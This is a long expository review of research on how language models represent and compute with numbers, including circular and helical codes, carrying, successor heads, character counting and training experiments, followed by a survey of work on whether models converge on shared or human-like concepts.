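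Kantamneni and Tegmark also describe the view of Nikankin and colleagues that models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, each carried out by particular neurons, rather than a definite algorithm. This view is hard to distinguish from the rotation account, because a neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 can look like a heuristic until it is examined with its neighbours and appears to be part of a circle. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 28 neurons fall into groups by period, and the outputs of each group add up to an arrow that points to the right place on its circle. A loose collection of rules therefore seems an incomplete description, at least for that model.

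Long sums also require carrying. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a newer model, 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to account for carries from columns it has not yet written.

In the sum 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the hundreds column adds up to 5, the tens column to 14 and the ones column to 11. The tens and ones together are worth 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the first digit of the answer is 6. Wen and colleagues found that the model's vectors tracked the unrounded value, including the part after the decimal point. They propose that the model estimates this value with some noise and then rounds down. If the true value is 0.98, a little noise can push the estimate past 1 and make the digit one too high.

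The model's errors clustered where this account predicts. Probes could often read the correct digit from the vectors even when the model wrote a wrong one, and the researchers used these readings to correct many of its mistakes. So Qwen3-4B seems to have something like a carry, but it isn't the exact 0, 1 or 2 that children write above a column.

### Finding the next item

The successor function takes any number to the next. *Successor Heads* (2023) found attention heads that do something similar. The researchers gave a head one item from a sequence and checked whether its output favoured the item that follows. The sequences included the numbers from 1 to 200, the days of the week and the months. They counted a head as a successor head if it passed for more than half of all the items. These heads also help models predict the next number in a numbered list.

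*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) found one attention head in GPT-2 Small that scored 90.63% on number words, compared with an average of 2.97% across all heads. When given a month, the head produced the next ordinal number instead of the next month, so "February" would lead to something like "third". This fits the later finding that Llama 3.1 8B converts months into numbers.

Models seem to differ in how they find the next item in a sequence. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested three small models, which continued sequences correctly between 76% and 81% of the time. In OLMo and OLMoE, the leading candidates for successor heads attended mostly to the latest item, as expected from the 2023 work. In Pythia, the top candidate gave 91% of its attention to the item before that.

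A successor head that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" moves to the next item in a list, but Tuesday isn't one more than Monday. The days and months also start again after the last one, which the Dedekind–Peano axioms don't allow for numbers. So a successor head supplies the order of the count list without the quantities, much like the placeholder structure in Carey's theory.

### Counting characters in a line

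The numbers in an addition problem are written as digits, but Gurnee and colleagues studied a task in which Claude 3.5 Haiku must work out a quantity itself. In text with a fixed line width, the model must predict where each line will end. It therefore has to estimate how many characters the line already contains, even though it receives tokens of varying length rather than characters.

The researchers wrapped text at widths from 15 to 150 characters. In the early layers, they found ten features that each responded to a different range of the character count, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges overlapped, and they were wider at higher counts. The average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation.

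The model stores the character count along a curve, although a linear probe also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. The curve separates neighbouring counts better than a straight line would. The model also uses the curve. When researchers deleted the six dimensions that contain it, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks, but its other predictions barely changed. When they changed the count at the end of a 42-character line, the model changed its prediction about whether to start a new line.

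Several attention heads build the count by multiplying the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then adjusting for longer or shorter tokens. Other heads rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up, slightly offset, with a similar curve for the line width, and they respond most strongly when only a few characters remain. Nothing assigns one number to each character, so this isn't counting in the strict sense. In the early layers the count is only approximate, and probes for the exact count were typically off by about five.

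### A compressed number line

The approximate number system behaves as if numbers lay on a logarithmic scale. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) looked for such a scale in six models. They took the models' vectors for numbers near 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, found the direction in which the vectors varied most, and measured how fast the gaps between the groups grew along it. Each gap would be ten times the last on a linear scale, while all the gaps would be equal on a logarithmic one, for a growth factor of 1. The measured factors ranged from 0.54 to 1.33.

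The result depends partly on the method. When the researchers looked instead for the direction that best predicted the numbers, the spacing was less compressed, and in Mistral 7B it was roughly even. With the first method, Llama 3.1 8B kept the numbers in order poorly (a rank correlation of 0.41, against at least 0.93 for the other models). Strings of random letters also lined up fairly well in two of the models, so some of the apparent order may come from the length of the strings.

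Cacioli compared the vectors for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A logarithmic scale described the distances between the vectors better than a linear scale at every layer in the main analysis. In Llama's best layers, these distances had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with logarithmic distance, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for linear distance. Cacioli suggests that this may be because small numbers are much more common in text.

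The probes in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* predicted the logarithm of each number, and *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) accordingly describes the result as a line in logarithmic space. The result therefore agrees with Cacioli's more than the paper's title suggests, although Cacioli treats it as a rival. Cacioli's result also doesn't count against circular representations, because all the numbers above 10 in Cacioli's sample were multiples of 5, which makes patterns in the last digit very hard to see.

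It is less clear whether the models use the logarithmic line. Cacioli asked them which of two quantities was larger when the two were written in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's Weber fraction was 0.20, so it needed a difference of about 20% to tell two quantities apart reliably. This is within the human range, though the estimate is imprecise (0.04 to 0.36). Mistral has a similar number line, but its fraction was 0.53, outside the human range.

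Cacioli then shifted Llama's vectors along the direction for size. In an early layer, this affected its number comparisons about four times as much as shifts in random directions did. In a later layer, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it affected them only about 1.2 times as much. The model therefore apparently didn't use its clearest number line to compare numbers, though this test could have missed a use that doesn't follow a single straight direction.

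### Is the rough route an approximate number system?

When a model adds 36 and 59, one route gives the last digit exactly and another gives a sum of about 92. The evidence so far is against equating the rough route with the approximate number system.

The errors of the approximate number system grow in proportion to the number being estimated, a pattern known as Weber's law. On the helix, 5 and 6 are as far apart as 95 and 96, both along the line and on the circle with a period of 100. If the noise were the same everywhere, the model's estimates would be as precise near 90 as near 10, whereas a person's would be about nine times less precise near 90. Goodfire's summary mentions Weber's law to explain why the largest circle is imprecise, but the numbers are evenly spaced around that circle.

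Evenly spaced numbers could still produce errors that follow Weber's law if the noise grew with the number. Researchers could test this by disabling the exact route and checking whether the errors spread out as the sums get larger. Feucht and colleagues came close to this test when they deleted the two neurons for odd and even sums, but they were testing whether the answers blurred and did not test whether they blurred more for larger sums.

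The rough route also takes a different input from the approximate number system, which lets an infant judge roughly how many dots are in a group without using symbols. The rough route starts from numerals the model has already identified, and is more like an adult's quick judgement that 36 + 59 is a bit under 100.

The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a better match. The model has to extract the quantity from its input, its features cover wider ranges as the count rises, and interventions show that it uses the result. Gurnee and colleagues compare the widening ranges with the way animals perceive number. But infants have their number sense before they learn any number words, while the model learned to estimate line length from text full of number words. Predicting a line break also doesn't require the model to link its estimate to a number word, so this example can't show how "seven"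 could get its meaning.

### Do repeating codes make numbers cyclic?

Rips and colleagues asked why children don't conclude that numbers start again after ten. A model that represents numbers with circles might seem to represent them as starting again in just this way, since 5 and 15 fall at the same point on a circle with a period of 10.

In the formula, the size component a rules this out because it differs for every number. The experiments provide weaker evidence that the models depend on this component. Four circles without the line worked almost as well as the full helix (6.83 against 7.21). The circles alone were enough because the numbers inserted were all below 100, and no two of those share a position on the largest circle.

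The circles become ambiguous above 100. When Feucht and colleagues moved the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, both 14 and 114 became more likely answers. These numbers have the same position on every circle with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The researchers suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds in calculations with months because they are never needed there. It answers ordinary sums correctly, so it must also represent the hundreds in some way in those sums.

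The month questions are also the best evidence that the model doesn't treat numbers as cyclic. Months start again after 12, so a cyclic number system would suit them, but Llama 3.1 8B computes an ordinary sum that can go past 12. It represents 9 and 21 differently even though both lead to September. When asked for twenty months after October, it often reached 30 internally but failed to convert it into the right month. For offsets of up to a year, most of its errors came on questions that crossed the end of the year. It also did badly when asked directly for remainders after division by 7, 12 or 24.

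Ordinary written numbers are built from cycles too. The last digit repeats every ten numbers and the last two digits every hundred, yet people who write 5, 15 and 25 know they are different numbers. A representation built from cycles can tell numbers apart if its parts together identify a single number, and for the numbers in these experiments they usually do. The circle for odd and even puts 36 and 37 on opposite sides, although they are almost indistinguishable on a logarithmic line.

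A helix fitted to the numbers from 0 to 99 doesn't represent every whole number. GPT-J's vectors change abruptly at 100, where a third digit appears, and Llama 3.1 8B splits any number above 999 into several tokens. Beyond those points the models need some way to combine the pieces, which the helix doesn't describe.

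## Training experiments on where number representations come from

Language models represent a number partly by its place in cycles of 2, 5 and 10, and at least some of them add by combining these cycles. Analyzing a trained model can't show whether the cycles come from number itself, the decimal system, the training text or the network's design. The experiments in *Convergent Evolution* separate these possibilities by training new models and changing one factor at a time.

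### The same periods everywhere

The researchers looked for cycles by applying a Fourier transform to each system's vectors for the whole numbers from 0 to 999. The transform measures how strongly the vectors repeat at each period, and it showed peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language-trained system they examined. These included large transformers such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, models with quite different designs, such as Mamba, and older word embeddings that give each word one fixed vector.

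The same peaks appeared without a model when the researchers counted how often each number occurs in a body of text and used that count alone as the number's representation. This is presumably because writers favour round numbers. If 40 is more common than 39 or 41, and 50 more common than 49 or 51, the counts rise and fall every ten numbers. A peak in a model's vectors may therefore mean only that the model has learned how common each number is.

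For this reason the researchers distinguish two levels of convergence between models. In spectral convergence, the models' number vectors have peaks at the same periods. In geometric convergence, the vectors are also arranged so that a linear probe can read a number's remainder, such as its last digit (the remainder after division by 10).

### A strong cycle that a probe can't read

The researchers proved that the first level doesn't guarantee the second. A small example shows why. Suppose a system represents each number n from 0 to 99 by a single value,

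e(n) = r + Bm,

where r is the last digit, m is the number of tens and B is a constant. The code for 36 is then 6 + 3B. Two choices of B give very different results:

| B | Code for 36 | Code for 37 | Code for 46 | Power at period 10 | Last digits a linear classifier can get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.03 | 7.03 | 6.04 | 825 | 100 of 100 |
| 10 | 36 | 37 | 46 | 825 | 19 of 100 |

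The power measures the strength of the cycle, including any faster waves that fit into it. It depends only on how far apart the groups of numbers with the same last digit are, on average:

Φ = N × S,

- Φ is the total power at period 10.
- N is the number of numbers, here 100.
- S is the average squared distance of the ten group averages from the overall average.

The group averages are always one apart, because each last digit occurs once with every number of tens. S is therefore 8.25 and Φ is 825 for any B. If Φ were zero, all the group averages would be equal, and a linear probe could not use differences between them.

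But a probe also needs each group to be compact. The spread within a group is 8.25 × B². When B is 0.01, this is 10,000 times smaller than S, and the codes for numbers ending in 6 all lie between 6 and 6.09, well away from those for numbers ending in 7. When B is 10, the spread is 100 times larger than S. The code is then the number itself, so the last digits run from 0 to 9 repeatedly along the line.

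With B = 10, a linear classifier can cut a line into at most ten stretches, one for each digit. It can do no better than to label 0 to 10 as "0", 11 to 21 as "1", and so on, with only 99 left to label as "9". Nine of the stretches contain two correct answers and the last contains one, for a total of 19 out of 100. Guessing would get 10. With numbers up to 999, the best possible result is 109 out of 1,000, barely above chance.

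A low probe score therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing. When B is 10, the code identifies every number, and a person could read the last digit from it at once. The score measures whether the last digit is in a form that a network's next layer could easily use.

The example also proves slightly less than the researchers' phrase "Fourier spikes" suggests. With B = 10, neighbouring periods have about as much power as period 10, so no peak would stand out. The raw frequencies are a better example, since they have clear peaks but a probe trained on them to read the last digit stays at chance.

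### Changing the text

For the main experiments, the researchers trained transformers with about 300 million weights on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. Each number from 0 to 999 had its own token, so nothing in the tokens indicated that 36 and 46 share a digit.

They scored each probe by how far it beat guessing:

score = 100 × (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

where T is the number of possible remainders. Zero is chance and 100 is perfect. For last digits, a score of 85.4 means that the probe was right about 87% of the time.

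They then altered the text, trained the model again from the beginning and compared the scores:

| Training text | What the model could no longer learn from | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible to one another | Some links between numbers | 77.2 |
| Cut into windows of 64 tokens | Wider context | 72.0 |
| Only one number visible at a time | All links between numbers | 45.0 |
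| Cut into windows of two tokens | Everything except one neighbouring token | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | Links between numbers and the words around them | 28.8 |
| Numbers drawn at random | Everything except how common each number is | About 0 |

The peaks at 2, 5 and 10 were almost the same in every case, even when the numbers were random. But the readable last digit depended on several kinds of information, the most important of which was apparently the link between a number and the words around it. To break this link, the researchers kept the words of each text but replaced its numbers with a run of numbers from other documents, so that "a 12-inch pizza" might become "a 487-inch pizza". They didn't identify which phrases matter, but expressions such as "about 40" and "about 70" are plausible candidates because they put numbers with the same last digit next to similar words.

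Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how patterns in which words occur together can produce waves in their representations. They studied simple word embeddings, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If this frequency depends only on how far apart two words are on some scale, such as the distance between two years, the words' vectors must vary in waves along that scale. The pattern is robust because how often many other words appear also depends on the same scale. The vectors for calendar months kept the pattern even after the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Similarly, a model that never saw two numbers together could still learn much about last digits.

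Distance alone doesn't explain the periods, though. In the version of the theory that best fits months and years, waves get steadily weaker as their periods get shorter, so a period of 10 would not stand out from 9 or 11. Something specific to how people write and choose numbers must produce the peaks.

The study that altered the texts also tested whether the difference matters for arithmetic. It gave two of the models extra training on sums of six-digit and nine-digit numbers. The model that had learned from normal text improved much faster than the one that had learned from random numbers. This fits the idea that readable last digits help with addition, but the second model had also missed everything else that normal text contains about numbers.

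Children learn the first number words from small sets of objects, whereas these models had no such sets and learned from the text around numbers. The models also needed far more evidence. *LastWords* (2026) points out that people learn to read large numbers aloud after learning the basic words, counting to 100 and seeing a few larger examples, while a model may have seen thousands of examples in English.

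### Changing the network

Two learners can form different representations from the same experience. The researchers trained an LSTM, a recurrent network, on the same normal text as the transformer. Its vectors had even more power at period 10 than the transformer's, but the probe still performed near chance. In the terms of the example above, the spread within each group was much larger than the distance between groups. The LSTM's peaks closely resembled those of the raw frequencies, so it may have learned little about numbers beyond how common they are.

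Size may have contributed, since the LSTM had 232 million weights and the transformer 320 million, but an LSTM with a third as many layers did no worse. Residual connections, a small change in design that adds a layer's input to its output, raised the score for odd and even from chance to 85 and the score for the last digit to 39.

Recurrence was not the problem either, since two modern recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, scored between 69.7 and 80.1 on the last digit. The optimizer, the rule for adjusting the weights during training, also affected the scores. The transformer scored 85.4 with an optimizer called Muon and 72.1 with the more common AdamW, while Mamba-2 did slightly better with AdamW.

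### Learning from sums alone

Models can also develop readable cycles without training on ordinary text. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on only sums of numbers with up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into chunks of three digits. With both optimizers, the vectors developed clear peaks, and probes could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

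The chunks help to explain this. Each chunk c of the answer follows the rule

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000,

where a and b are the matching chunks of the two numbers, and "mod 1000" means the remainder after division by 1,000. In 1,700 + 2,600, the last chunks add up to 1,300, so the model has to write 300 and carry 1. It must therefore learn to add in a cycle of 1,000, and 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000.

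When every number and every answer was below 1,000, each fitted into a single token and no sum wrapped around. The cycles then depended on the optimizer and the random starting weights, and the probes stayed near chance. The same happened with six-digit sums when most six-digit numbers had their own tokens. The way a program splits written numbers into tokens can therefore determine whether a network represents their remainders.

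The researchers also trained models on six-digit sums written in other bases. In base 15, for example, the digits run from 0 to 14, and "10" means fifteen.

| Base | Remainders that a probe could read well |
|---|---|
| 10 | After division by 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | After division by 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | None |

The periods depended on the numeral system. The researchers explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem, which gives the conditions under which a large cycle is equivalent to a combination of smaller ones. In base 10, a model can find the last digit of a sum by separately finding the sum's remainders after division by 2 and by 5. For example, 7 is the only digit that is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. In base 15, the model can use 3 and 5. Base 16 has no such split because its only prime factor is 2.

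This explains why there was no shortcut in base 16, but it doesn't fully explain why the distinction between odd and even also disappeared. Two odd numbers have an even sum in any base, and the last digit of a base-16 number still shows whether the number is odd. One might expect a model to learn this if it represented numbers independently of how people write them.

### Gradual growth and sudden steps

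During training on normal text, the power at periods 2, 5 and 10 and the probes' accuracy both rose smoothly from the start. Nothing resembled the moment when a child begins to use counting to produce sets of any size.

One of the runs on single-token sums did show a sudden change. The network got all its training sums right but failed on new ones until somewhere between 1.5 and 2 billion tokens into training, when its accuracy on new sums jumped, a pattern researchers call grokking. A second run with the same training data but different random starting weights never learned to solve new sums.

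The smooth curve is evidence that the number vectors don't all reorganise at once. It doesn't rule out smaller steps, because each point averages over a thousand numbers. If the vectors for different numbers reorganised at different times, the average would still rise smoothly, just as averaging over many children would hide the month in which each one learned to count out sets.

The two curves also measure different things, since the Give-N task records what a child can do and the probes recorded an internal property of models that had not been asked to count. An ability can appear quickly while the representations behind it improve slowly. The researchers also did not report whether the vectors for small numbers settled first, as the smallest number words do in children.

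### How closely model families agree

The controlled models were small. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2026) compared eight finished models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. They measured how similar each model's input vectors were for every pair of numbers, then compared these patterns of similarity between models. In every pair of models, the patterns agreed better for numbers than for randomly chosen pieces of words, although some Phi models were less well aligned with the rest.

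The models also had the same 63 strongest frequencies. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest number for which agreement was perfect, so the match is less striking than it sounds. But agreement was much lower for random pieces of words at the same cutoff.

The paper calls number representations "broadly interchangeable", but its evidence comes mainly from layers within a single model. A probe trained on one layer could usually read numbers from that model's other layers, except the first and last. The researchers did not train a probe on Llama and use it on Phi. They found the same arrangement of numbers across model families, but two models can share an arrangement while placing it along different directions.

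The two papers are compatible, even though one emphasises universal agreement and the other warns that shared peaks mean little, because sharing frequencies is different from encoding number information that probes can recover. Shared frequencies are weak evidence, since bare counts of numbers in text have the same peaks. But Štefánik and colleagues also trained probes that identified the exact value of numbers held back from training, with over 90% accuracy in most cases, which raw frequencies could hardly provide. Likewise, *Convergent Evolution* reports scores above 98 for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in eight finished models with between 124 million and 671 billion weights. Well-trained models of several designs thus agree at both levels, although the LSTM shows that such agreement isn't automatic.

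At least one model, OLMo 2 32B, is an exception. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) found almost no wave pattern in its input vectors, yet it got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. The model might build the cycles in later layers. The later study left out models with more than 30 billion weights for lack of hardware, so it presumably didn't include OLMo 2 32B.

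Even models that share the cycles may rely on them to different degrees. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found a small set of directions in Gemma 4 12B that they could use to replace one answer with another. The directions most closely aligned with the cycles produced 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Number or notation

All these models learned mostly from numbers written in decimal digits, so their agreement with one another could come from number itself or from this shared notation.

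The periods seem to come from notation, since they change with the base. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B uses decimal periods even to add months. But no simple feature of a decimal number reveals its remainder after division by 7, and seven of the eight finished models in *Convergent Evolution* scored close to chance or below it on these remainders. The largest, DeepSeek-V3, scored 84.4, so a large model can represent a property that is hard to see in a number's digits.

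Performance can also depend on the shapes of the digits. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave four large models from 2024 and 2025 the same arithmetic problems in 20 other scripts. Accuracy fell by about 66% to 87% on average, even though the models could usually convert the numerals into ordinary digits when asked. Giving the models a list matching each digit to its ordinary equivalent helped most. So these models had learned most of what they needed but often failed to apply it.

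Converting between bases is a more demanding test, because the digits change. In *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025), only eight of the 108 models trained to do this reached 98% accuracy. Six of the eight converted base 4 into base 2, 8 or 32, which requires only regrouping binary digits. But Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find a chosen digit of a number below 1,000 in any base from 2 to 30. The transformers were right on 99.83% of new combinations of number and base. Transformers can therefore learn to work with numbers in more than one notation, at least within a limited range and when the training requires it.

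Other evidence suggests that models represent the size of numbers as well as their written form. Cacioli found that size explained 55% to 63% of the variation in the distance between numbers' vectors, while digit count explained only 8% to 15%. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* reports that a single probe could read the size of numbers from Mistral 7B whether they were written as ordinary decimals or in scientific notation, although such probes worked poorly on prompts other than those used to train them.

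In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared how several models represent numbers up to nine as digits ("3") and as words ("three"). Digits and words occupied separate regions of the models' representation space, but the numbers were arranged similarly within each region. In a version of Qwen2.5 trained on mathematics, one direction separated odd from even numbers in both formats.

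The most direct test comes from Juan and colleagues, who gave Gemma 4 12B sums and subtractions, such as 17 + 35 and 91 − 39 (both 52), as text or as pictures. When they used the directions that controlled the answer for text unchanged on pictures, or the reverse, they recovered 53.2% of the normal effect on average. When they first rotated and rescaled the directions, they recovered 91.4%. So the model arranges the answers in much the same way for text and pictures.

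This similarity might only reflect preparation to write the same digit. To check, the researchers separated the directions that determine the next digit from those that don't. They then combined the next-digit directions from an answer of 52 with the other directions from an answer of 57. The model still began with 5, but its top prediction for the following digit became 7 in 77.6% of cases. It had therefore represented more than the digit it was about to write.

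It is less certain that this extra content is a quantity. When the two answers were 52 and 67, the same operation most often produced 57, as it would if the second set of directions stored only the second digit. Those directions seem to contain more than that, since the researchers could use them to pick the right number out of 20 candidates 75.5% of the time. But a complete two-digit answer stored for later output would explain this accuracy as well as an abstract idea of the number would.

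Results for Mandarin speakers and bilingual children suggest that notation affects children too. But a child who can count out sets can connect "seven" with seven lemons as well as with the next word on a list. Juan and colleagues used pictures of typed sums, not groups of objects, but their method could test whether a model makes the same connection. A researcher could take the representation of seven from a picture of seven lemons, insert it into a written sum, and see whether the model continues as if it had read the digit 7.

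## Whether models converge on other human concepts

Shared decimal notation may explain why models agree about number, but it can't explain agreement about dogs or colours. Researchers have compared how models represent many such things. Their results bear on whether models come to agree with one another and whether they come to agree with people. These two claims are easy to confuse, but models could agree with one another perfectly and still all differ from people.

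### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks with different training data and objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. A photograph of an apple and the word "apple" are like two shadows of the same fruit. If a vision model and a language model both learn enough, the distance between their representations of apples and oranges should therefore be about the same in each model.

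Their main argument is that few representations can serve many tasks. A model that only has to tell apples from buses can do so in many ways, but each further task rules some of them out. Larger models are also more likely to be able to learn a good representation.

Two models' vectors can have different lengths and no axes in common, so the researchers compared each item's neighbours instead:

score(i) = |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k,

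where A(i) is the set of the k items closest to item i in one model, and B(i) is the same set in the other. The average over all items measures how well the models agree. Here is an invented example with four items and k = 1:

| Item | Nearest in the language model | Nearest in the vision model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Banana | Basketball | 0 |
| Banana | Orange | Orange | 1 |
| Basketball | Tennis racket | Orange | 0 |
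| Tennis racket | Basketball | Basketball | 1 |

The average is 0.5. Picking neighbours at random would give 1/3, or in general k / (n − 1) for n items.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did better on a range of visual tasks were more alike in which pictures they represented as similar. They then gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that the vision models represented as similar.

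### Fairer baselines and more pictures

Some of this agreement came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity measures rise just because the vectors are longer. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a lucky one. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues paired the pictures with the wrong captions at random, repeated the whole procedure many times, and rescaled the real score s:

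calibrated score = (s − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if s is below c.

Here c is a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceed. If c is 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 shrinks to 0.17.

After this correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of items lost most of their trend. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one popular measure, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour agreement. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

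You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, replied that models also share large-scale structure. For each model, they connected all the items with the shortest possible set of links, then counted the links that two models had in common. More capable models shared more links. The trend weakened when the researchers gave each shared link a weight for how well its lengths d₁ and d₂ in the two models matched:

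w = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ).

With τ = 1, a link that is twice as long in one model as in another keeps half its weight. With τ = 0.01, a link whose length differs by 2% keeps only 14%. Independently trained models could hardly pass so strict a test, so their failure is weak evidence about whether they roughly agree on distances.

A more serious objection is that the measured agreement depends on the number of pictures. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the collection from 1,024 captioned pictures to 15 million and still compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours. Agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but pairs of vision models, or of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections.

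In a small collection, vision and language models may both match a car to the only other car. Among millions of pictures, a vision model can match it to a car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, agreement no longer fell as the collection grew. The models therefore share broad categories but organise the items within them differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. Recent language models that did better on reasoning tests did not agree more with vision models, although the original trend had predicted that they would.

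Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, 2026) recovered the trend for newer models by using better captions. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between a language model's score on a general knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. But they used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, so their result concerns broad categories and doesn't answer Koepke and colleagues' objection.

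Herbst and colleagues also found no significant correlation between agreement and scores on mathematical word problems. They suggest these problems depend less on the knowledge that pictures and text share. Convergence on everyday objects is therefore weak evidence about number.

The training task may also limit agreement. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separate models learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their training pairs different views of the same states of the world. Next-token prediction doesn't pair views directly. A text encoder from the study, with 109 million weights, agreed with vision models more closely than language models 660 times its size did.

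### Natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a broader idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. One part is that many kinds of mind, including artificial ones, learn approximately the same summaries of the world. A separate part is that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language.

The mathematical core is the natural latent, which a less technical essay, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, introduces with two drawings. Alice draws random green and purple lines. She sends Bob a copy of only the green ones, and he adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines, G, then have two properties:

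- Someone who knows G learns nothing more about Bob's picture B from Alice's picture A. In symbols, P(A, B | G) = P(A | G) × P(B | G).
- Either picture is enough to work out G.

G thus contains exactly what the pictures share. What dogs have in common is meant to relate to individual dogs in the same way that G relates to the pictures.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can express another's hidden variables in its own terms. Suppose a second agent makes the same predictions about the pictures but explains them with a different variable, H, and that A and B are also independent once H is known. An observer can work out G from either picture and must get the same answer from both. Given that independence, this is possible only if H fixes G, so the second agent must have the information in G.

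A farmer who sees the same flock in the morning and in the evening can get the number of sheep from either view, but the sheep also look the same in both. An agent that captures everything the two views have in common will therefore have the information about number, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it represents number separately. The children in Izard, Streri and Spelke's puppet experiment seemed to be in this position, since they tracked particular puppets and not how many there were.

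In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), the main published critique, Chan, Lang and Jenner worked out proofs for several of Wentworth's results, but argued that the theorems fell well short of the claims about real minds and that the research programme had produced few experiments. The 2025 theorem still assumes that the two agents already make the same predictions, but a three-year-old and an adult make different ones.

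### Choosing the odd one out

Testing the claim about people requires human judgments, such as those from the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains why the third object matters. Tomato and milk belong together if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine. The THINGS collection now has 4.7 million such judgments from 12,340 people about 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

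People often disagree with each other, so no model can match every answer. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) puts the highest achievable accuracy at about 67%, compared with 33% for guessing. It found that a vision network's size and design made almost no difference to its agreement with people, while its training data and objective mattered much more. The lack of benefit from size suggests that models don't automatically approach human concepts as they become more capable.

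Language models show a similar pattern. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) collected 35,000 similarity judgments from each of 77 models. Models trained to follow instructions matched people's judgments more closely, but the number of weights had little effect. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), Llama 3 70B's representations also stayed below the human ceiling.

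Developers can train a model to agree with people more closely. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues reported in 2025 that they adjusted one vision model to fit people's odd-one-out choices, then used it to label a large set of pictures for training other models. The retrained models matched human similarity judgments better and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. This shows that networks can learn human ideas of similarity from human judgments, but not that they would develop those ideas without such judgments.

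A model can also put things in the right categories without organising them as people do. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), by Chen Shani and colleagues, compared language models' embeddings with classic psychological data. The models' broad categories matched people's fairly well, but the models poorly captured how typical people consider each item to be of its category. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, for instance.

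How much a model's differences from people matter depends on the concept. In a 1983 study by Sharon Armstrong and colleagues, people rated 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, though they knew that a number is either odd or not. A model without that preference would differ from people but could still have the concept of an odd number.

People's answers are also more consistent across tasks than those of language models. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, a 2023 study, compared two ways of measuring how 30 concepts relate, listing an object's features and judging which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. The two methods gave similar results for people, but the results for the language models of the time depended more on the task.

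### What text leaves out

A model that learns only from text might lack mainly what people learn through their senses. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared language models with people and found that the models did well on some aspects of concepts, such as emotion, but much worse on those connected with sensation and movement.

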